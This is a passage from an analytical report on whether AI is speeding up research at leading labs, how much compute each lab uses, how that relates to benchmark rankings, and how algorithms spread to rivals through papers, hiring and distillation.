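That is well short of 4–9x. Timing may explain part of the difference, since code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa also leaves out any help with reading, planning or interpreting results. But even 4x would be hard to reach through coding alone, because code output would have to be 16 times the old level. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's researchers had more chips, which Cotra's third step rules out.

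### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that faster researchers give a lab a strong reason to buy more experiment compute, because each chip becomes more valuable when researchers have more ideas to test on it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in research compute.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, calculates how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and extra compute costs the same per unit, the lab does best to increase research compute K times too. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so when both grow K times, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying those shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to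 AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

Tadepalli also cites METR's interviews, in which one Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next 12 months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to buy more.

If Tadepalli is right, researchers need a much smaller speedup than Cotra calculates. When labour and experiment compute rise together, research speeds up by the same factor as labour, so the required labour speedup doesn't have to be squared. The table uses Cotra's equal weights and a past software share of between half and two thirds of progress. It leaves out the correction for discoveries getting harder.

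| Overall acceleration | Software progress | Labour acceleration if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour acceleration if experiment compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.6–1.8x | 2.6–3.2x | 1.6–1.8x |
| 1.9x | 2.4–2.8x | 5.5–7.8x | 2.4–2.8x |
| 3x | 4–5x | 16–25x | 4–5x |

In the last column, METR's main estimate requires a labour acceleration of 2.4–2.8x, close to Kwa's figures. This makes Tadepalli's account more plausible, but the match could be a coincidence, given how uncertain all the inputs are.

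The weakest assumption is that extra compute always costs the same per unit. Tadepalli concedes this is probably false. Chips are scarce, and the more of them a lab takes from training or customers, the more valuable the work it gives up for each one. The next table applies Greenblatt's formula to a lab whose researchers become 4 times as productive and which adds compute until another unit is no longer worth its cost.

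| Rise in the cost of extra compute with each doubling | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the speedup from AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15x | 2.8x | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5x | 2x | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5x | 1.5x | 81% | 64% |
| 4x | 1.35x | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli emphasises that the cost would have to rise about 2.5x with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. In the table, this means AI's share of the speedup explained by AI and compute together. The claim that AI caused less than half of the whole acceleration is more fragile because, with this formula, it fails once the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling. That claim is safer if labour and compute are complements, as the staff interviews suggest, because a lab then has to add compute even when it is expensive. In that case, AI's share of the combined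 speedup stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

Tadepalli considers two other objections. First, Anthropic may have been slow to move compute into research. But AI would get 80% of the combined credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a lab that constantly reviews how it uses its chips. Second, labour may matter far more than compute, with weights of perhaps 0.9 and 0.1. Tadepalli answers that labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which would make little sense if labour were so much more important.

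The spending figures offer little support for the full adjustment. You reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is growth of about 4x a year. If research compute had ended up 2.5x above that trend after one year, it would have grown about tenfold. Research already accounted for most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so its share a year earlier would have to have been very low.

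Spending does seem to have jumped in mid-2026, because the third-quarter figure is higher than the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the whole first half, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. But a jump that late can explain little of an acceleration that began in October 2025. On this evidence, Anthropic probably added some extra research compute but less than Tadepalli's central case assumes, so AI's direct share is more likely above half than below it.

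The disagreement with METR is also partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the extra experiments would not have happened without AI. AI could then account for 80% of the acceleration in total but only 44% directly. Anthropic may have bought some of the chips anyway, because it could afford them. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue growth at about 10x a year, compared with 3–4x for OpenAI. METR does not appear to have replied publicly to Tadepalli.

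The direct share matters more when comparing labs, because a rival with equally good AI but no spare chips could get the 44% but not the 36%.

### Fast assistants, weak inventors

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. Google found that AI was automating some components of the work but that humans remained involved.

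This was despite heavy use of AI in coding. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from the same report showing that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. A large gain in one component can add little to the total. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23%, but this cut total training time by only about 1%, so that part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

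On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the lab's recent gains and faster releases to AI's help in improving itself. The interview gave no figure for the effect. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they were variants of one generation, so the number of releases is weak evidence of the speed of research. Earlier in the month, Kavukcuoglu had said that AI agents controlled only part of the compute used to train the next Gemini.

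Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can do the inventive part of research without human help. In its first trial, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents had to find a new training technique that would work as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the gain from the human method.

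InnovationEval has so far used only one invention, and it measures AI working alone. Its result is compatible with METR's, because an assistant that can't invent a method can still help a researcher test one much faster. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

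AI does much better when someone else has defined the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste by giving 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill did not affect the outcome. For each problem, Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert and measured how much experiment compute each needed to reach the same score.

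The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts (95% interval 1.15–4.37x). Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab that used all its experiment compute this efficiently would do research about 1.45 times as fast. The advantage would be most useful to a lab short of chips. However, the problems were small, limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent, and good judgment at that scale may not carry over to experiments near the size of a commercial model.

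Sherburn's data also leave it unclear whether AI's research taste is improving faster than before. Measured by compute saved, it has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months earlier, but the trend in final scores did not change. Both can be true if experts' scores rise slowly with more compute, because a small gain in score then equals a large saving in compute.

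Newer models also speed up people on a well-defined task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. The study compared two AI models, so the speedup over working without AI could be larger. But participants started with a clear goal and an easy way to measure success, which researchers often lack when they look for a new algorithm.

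### One lab's speed and its lead

METR's 1.9x compares Anthropic with its own past. Measuring Anthropic's lead would require a comparison with another lab over the same period. Suppose two labs start level, and effective compute normally grows 10x a year. If one lab speeds up to 1.9 times that pace and the other doesn't speed up, the first will be about 8x ahead in effective compute after a year. If the other speeds up to 1.4 times the normal pace, the lead will be about 3x.

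Nobody has published a measurement like METR's for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration suggests that Anthropic was gaining ground in automated research, but the two companies may mean different things by acceleration, and DeepMind's later statements suggest otherwise. Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute because much of Anthropic's speedup appeared only in models it had not released. Its rivals may also have unreleased models that would change the comparison.

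The 1.9x is not a progress multiplier of the kind in AI 2027 either, because METR compared two periods that also differed in staff, chips and the discoveries still to be made. The comparison also leaves out any speedup from the AI help researchers already had in the earlier period. Cotra's 2–3x for software progress is closer to a multiplier, but it depends on the assumptions about training compute and AI's share of the credit.

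Separate figures for experiment compute would make the assessment more useful for comparing labs. If Anthropic's speedup came mostly from better AI assistance, a rival would need equally good AI to match it. If a large part came from extra experiments, a rival with more chips could match that part even with weaker AI. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor the measures it proposed in September. Those measures would help separate the two causes if rivals also published them and the compute figures separated experiments from training.

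## Which labs have the most compute, and whether it has put them ahead

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, with Google DeepMind close behind and Anthropic third. By November 2026, Anthropic had the top model in an independent ranking. No lab has reached the top with very little compute, but among the largest labs, compute has been a poor predictor of which one leads.

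### How much compute each lab uses

Epoch AI's latest estimates, published in September 2026, cover all the compute a lab uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. The table gives medians in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures for 2024 and for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
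|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 3.1x |

No lab publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI works from indirect evidence, which is much better for some labs than for others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate the number of chips, based on the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same number, 1.64 million. Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI has a narrow range because its parent, SpaceX, is a listed company that has described its data centres in detail.

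Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that its chips, many of them designed by Amazon and Google, may have been cheaper.

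The order of the top three is less certain than the medians suggest. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the intervals imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind and about an 80% chance that DeepMind used more than Anthropic.

### Google's chips and DeepMind's chips

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). DeepMind used less than a third of them. Epoch AI gets from the first number to the second in three steps:

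1. Chips take weeks or months to install, so only about 69% of Google's were running, or 3.42 million.
2. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the half that Google kept for itself.
3. DeepMind's share of the running chips then comes to about 46%, or 1.58 million.

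The estimate depends most on the guesses in the second step, which could put DeepMind's share between 32% and 67%. The other chips run Google's advertising and recommendation systems or serve outside cloud customers, including Anthropic.

DeepMind may have had more compute for research than OpenAI, even with less in total. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. But Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks a unit of compute may cost Google less than half what it costs OpenAI.

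Meta's AI lab also gets only part of its company's compute. Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used, but it probably devoted about half of its running chips to choosing posts and advertisements for its social networks.

### AI 2027's forecast so far

Dean expected the leading company to have 9% of the world's compute between July 2025 and February 2026, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.74 million, which is very close. That was about 9% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and 11% of those probably running, based on the world totals in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

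The forecast did less well on the other labs. The table shows each lab's compute divided by OpenAI's.

| Lab | Dean, end of 2024 | Epoch AI, end of 2024 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AGI effort / DeepMind | 1.2 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Meta's AGI effort | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| xAI / SpaceXAI | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

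Google and Meta have moved in the direction Dean expected, but Anthropic and xAI have moved the other way. Dean overestimated Anthropic's starting compute and projected that it would fall behind OpenAI, but Epoch AI's figures show that it gained ground during 2025, and it has probably gained more since. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would bring the ratio between them close to 1. Dean's projection that OpenAI would have nearly twice Anthropic's compute by the end of 2027 looks doubtful on this evidence.

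China's share also looks lower than Dean expected. Dean expected Chinese AGI development to use 12% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that the share had been falling. The two figures differ in scope because Epoch AI's excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Compute rank and capability rank

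A dated ranking from outside the labs is useful for comparing compute with capability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Lab | Compute rank, end of 2025 | Best model on 27 October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
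| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Meta | 4 | Outside the top six | 50 or less |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | Outside the top six | 50 or less |
| Moonshot (China) | Unknown, but far lower | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |

For the five American labs, the rank correlation between compute and capability is 0.7 if Meta was ahead of SpaceXAI and 0.6 if it was behind. This is weak evidence of a link, because ranking five labs at random would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in eight.

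The scores also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at about an eighth of Opus 5.5's cost. The 23-point difference between Opus 5.5's settings is much larger than the 8 points between Anthropic and Google, so a lab can gain several places by using more compute per answer, without better algorithms or a larger training run.

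### Anthropic's lead with less compute than OpenAI

Anthropic's models led the index in September, October and November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 was first on an earlier version with 66, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the November model first with 65 on the new version. (Scores on different versions aren't comparable.)

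Some of the November lead came from heavy use of inference compute. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra in October. But Opus 5.5 had matched OpenAI's best model in October at $10.04, so expensive answers don't explain why Anthropic was competitive in the first place.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was also smaller in research compute than in total compute. OpenAI serves around a billion users and used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, which left about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic had nearly 800,000 if it gave two thirds of its compute to research, as it seems to have done in early 2026.

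Anthropic then grew very quickly. According to Epoch AI, it rented a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and its main Amazon site grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone bring Anthropic's total to about 1.67 million, close to OpenAI's six months earlier. OpenAI was also growing, and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, with about half going on short-term compute at higher prices.

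Anthropic therefore probably took the lead with somewhat less compute than OpenAI. The most likely explanation is better software, and METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before supports this. But a lab with perhaps three quarters of its rival's compute, and a larger share of that compute devoted to research, needs only a modest software advantage to catch up, so this case is only weak evidence that better algorithms can overcome a large shortage of chips.

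### Google as a compute-rich follower

Google comes closest to being a compute-rich follower. Compared with Anthropic, it had a compute edge K of about 1.3 at the end of 2025, but its best model was 8 points behind in October 2026. This case fits poorly with Lifland's assumption that compute is a good guide to which lab leads.

There are several possible reasons besides weaker algorithms. DeepMind's true figure could be as low as 1 million H100-equivalents, in which case it may have had no compute advantage. It also has to use some of its compute to serve Gemini in Google's search engine and other consumer products. DeepMind may also have put its effort into areas other than coding, which makes up a quarter of the index. Epoch AI judged in May that DeepMind was behind the top two labs in coding that requires many steps, but Gemini 4 Argon came first among the models Artificial Analysis measured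 on a test of automating office tasks.

Another explanation is that AI may be speeding up research more at Anthropic than at Google. In its October safety report, Google found no significant overall acceleration of research from AI, while METR found a large one at Anthropic. A lab with 1.3 times the compute would lose ground to a rival whose software improved twice as fast.

### Meta after Llama 4

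Meta had slightly more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and was building a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its next models, Llama 4. It released Llama 4 in 2025 but never released the largest version, Behemoth, which it trained on 32,000 H100s. Meta then hired top researchers from its rivals at very high salaries, spent about $15 billion to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

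The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). By 2 September, a later version ranked third on the index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Meta claimed to have caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

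Extra compute can't easily explain Meta's recovery. Meta's compute quadrupled in 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's grew faster. Meta went from having 0.64 times as much compute as OpenAI to 0.57 times, and from 1.2 times as much as Anthropic to 0.84 times. New staff and methods are a better explanation, unless the cloud capacity that Meta began renting in late 2025 grew very quickly in 2026.

It is also unclear how fully Meta recovered. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, no Meta model made the top six. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Meta's Muse Wonder model a score of 44, below Moonshot's Kimi. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new index. Meta's models may have been better prepared for the public tests, although the new version also changed the mix of skills. A fuller version of Muse Wonder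 still led one of the nine tests.

### xAI's build-out

At the end of 2024, xAI and Anthropic had almost the same compute, at 203,000 and 209,000 H100-equivalents, which makes them the closest thing to a controlled comparison. xAI was founded only in 2023 but had built one of the world's largest clusters. Its first 100,000 chips at the Colossus 1 data centre were running by September 2024, and another 100,000 by February 2025.

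Less than two years later, Anthropic topped the index and SpaceXAI was outside the top six. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Moonshot each led at least one of the nine tests, but SpaceXAI led none. Its earlier model, Grok 4, had used about five times as much compute as GPT-5 to reach similar performance. In May 2026 SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

The comparison also shows how capability can help a lab get more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and growth like this lets a lab buy more chips. Anthropic already had nearly twice SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, before that jump. Some of the correlation between compute and capability therefore comes from successful labs buying more chips, so the correlation overstates how much chips contribute to success.

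### Chinese labs

Chinese labs have done well with far less compute, but they have not led. Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than Anthropic alone used. Moonshot could have had only part of that, yet its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, 12 points behind the leader, and came first on a test of command-line tasks.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was only 3 points behind the leader. On the new version, Kimi was 12 points behind, and Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best open model already available scored 32. Most of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) measured the gap in time and found that open models had been about four months behind since January.

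Efficient algorithms explain only part of this. Chinese labs also rent chips abroad, use smuggled ones and train their models on the output of American ones. A lack of money may limit them as much as export controls do. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### A study of "secret sauce"

Six labs are too few to separate compute from everything else. The 809-model regression by Mertens and colleagues also estimates how efficient each developer is. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and has the form

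log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures the "secret sauce", a company's lasting advantage from its data, methods and engineering. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Since ten times the compute adds 0.79, a company with a developer effect of 0.79 does as well as the baseline group of small developers would with ten times its compute.

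Developers' lasting advantages account for 14–34% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample, and the most efficient developers get about 61 times as much from their compute as small developers do. But efficiency varies almost as widely among models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, a company's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

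Compute has contributed the most to gains at the frontier. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's secret sauce 0.3. Model-specific effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

Efficiency matters much more away from the frontier. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score of about 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Developers' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to this drop. When small developers are included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold.

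Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay in front without superior access to compute. The frontier result supports this only indirectly, because it compares two models released more than a year apart. It explains growth better than it explains one lab's lead over another.

Their data also let us compare labs in the same period. DeepSeek V3 scored 73.2% with an estimated 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% with 10²⁷·⁶, about 63 times as much. Given the regression's slope, that much more compute should have added 1.42 to the log-odds, but the difference was only 0.70. DeepSeek's model was therefore about 8 times as efficient, but it used so much less compute that it still scored lower. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside guess, so the 8x could be far off.

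The study can't be used to rank today's leading labs. The table converts its developer effects into efficiency relative to small developers. The rough 95% intervals don't account for uncertainty in the 0.79 figure, so the true intervals are even wider.

| Developer | Efficiency | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61x | 37–99x |
| xAI | 13x | 0.2–950x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2–550x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2–380x |
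| Google | 6x | 2–19x |
| Meta | 5x | 1–23x |
| DeepSeek | 2x | 0.6–8x |

The intervals for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide partly because the data seem to include at most three models from each. The results also change with the sample. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about twice Meta's across all 809 models, but about 31 times Meta's among the larger half of the major developers' models.

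Two other limits matter for 2026. The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because nobody could measure the compute they use for reasoning. The regression also gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period, so it would not capture a recent speedup in one lab's research, such as Anthropic's. The main result, that scaling was the largest source of progress at the frontier, held when the researchers dropped the closed models whose compute was a guess.

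### How fast a compute advantage can change

A lab can gain or lose compute much faster than factories can make new chips, because most labs rent their chips. Five large American technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used.

Buying new chips is the slower way for a lab to add compute. Chips usually come into use between six weeks and six months after the manufacturer records the sale, according to Epoch AI, and technical faults can delay them further. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 lost months in early 2025 because the racks overheated. Even SpaceX, which builds unusually fast, took about six months to add 278,000 H100-equivalents at its Colossus 2 site.

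Anthropic gained about as much from a single contract when it rented Colossus 1, which was already running. The deal also took the chips away from a competitor. SpaceX had 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. If Anthropic had 1.39 million before the deal (its total at the end of 2025 plus the growth at its Amazon site), K for SpaceXAI would have been about 1.0. Moving 280,000 from SpaceX to Anthropic lowers K by a third, to about 0.67. Anthropic's other new contracts would lower both values of K.

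Compute rented at short notice is expensive and easy to lose. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors found that either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. These agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month when all the compute is delivered.

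Anthropic's other suppliers are also competitors. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's share prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google has the most room to do this. If it had given DeepMind every chip it was running at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had 3.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times Anthropic's total. The gap would have been even wider because Anthropic would have lost the chips it rented from Google. Contracts and lost revenue make such a move unlikely. Google has instead agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026, for $920 million a month.

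Computing capacity bought under long-term contracts takes years to arrive. Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, but less than 8% of it falls due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost a quarter of the commitments either depend on conditions, such as a partner raising money or finding a site, or allow one side to withdraw. The longest commitments are for electricity, with some power agreements running for 20 years, four times as long as Anthropic's chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

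A lab can also increase its research compute without installing new chips, by moving chips over from serving customers. OpenAI split its compute evenly between the two in 2025, so moving a quarter of the customers' share would have raised its research and training compute by 25%. But the lab would lose revenue that it could have spent on more chips. Labs also can't move chips they don't control, which may include those that ran Claude on cloud companies' own platforms, about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

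Governments can also take away labs' access to compute. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese labs could use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chips inside China can partly replace those abroad. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI computing power, although Epoch AI cautions that rated speed may not match real performance.

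## How a leader's algorithms reach its rivals

An algorithm is information, so any number of labs can use it at once, whereas a chip can do only one lab's work at a time. When SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, SpaceX's own AI lab lost the use of those chips. A lead in algorithms therefore lasts only until rivals learn what the leader knows and put it to use.

Even when an idea is public, rivals need time to put it to use. Epoch AI notes that a lab that understood a rival's model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the rival kept improving. Labs that copy ideas also still need to run experiments. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiment compute than on final training runs, even though they can draw on other labs' discoveries.

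### Papers, people and rediscovery

Rivals could once learn a leader's algorithms most easily from its published research, but the leading labs have largely stopped publishing these details. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) contrasts OpenAI's 2019 publication on GPT-2, which described the architecture, data and algorithms, with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which gave almost no such details. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been "wrong" to share its research in the past, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

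Several Chinese labs still publish their algorithms. DeepSeek, for example, has described MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a method for training models to reason. Any lab can use these, including labs with far more compute. The leading labs may therefore now gain more from published ideas than other labs gain from the leaders' papers.

Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who change companies, now that labs publish less. Meta is the clearest recent case. It hired researchers from rivals in mid-2025, and its new group released its first model roughly nine months later. Meta also had to reorganise and train the model in that time, so it may have learned the rivals' ideas much sooner.

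Researchers move both to and from the leading lab, and the richest labs can usually outbid the rest. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Within China, knowledge seems to spread more freely. *Claude 4 Advances Code Gen, How DeepSeek Built V3 For $5.6m* attributes this partly to non-compete agreements being hard to enforce there, and partly to a work culture in which employees of different companies share ideas.

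A rival can also work out a method for itself once it knows the method exists. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first runner did. Epoch's best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

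Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, with similar results, the following January. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports hearing that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Ho adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the actual lag behind the original discovery was longer.

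*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, January 2025) explains why R1 could follow so quickly. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could afford to catch up. Amodei expected this "crossover point" to pass as labs began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the method. If that is right, a lead in algorithms is easiest to erase just after a breakthrough, before compute becomes the limit.

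R1 may not be an example of pure rediscovery, because in September 2026 three US government agencies accused DeepSeek of training R1 and V3 partly on the outputs of American models.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Strictly, the term means training the smaller model on the probabilities that the larger one assigns to every possible output, but outsiders usually see only the finished text.

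Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) was reporting a single operation by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

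These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the accusations don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

Experiments give a better idea of what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples from R1. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

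| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
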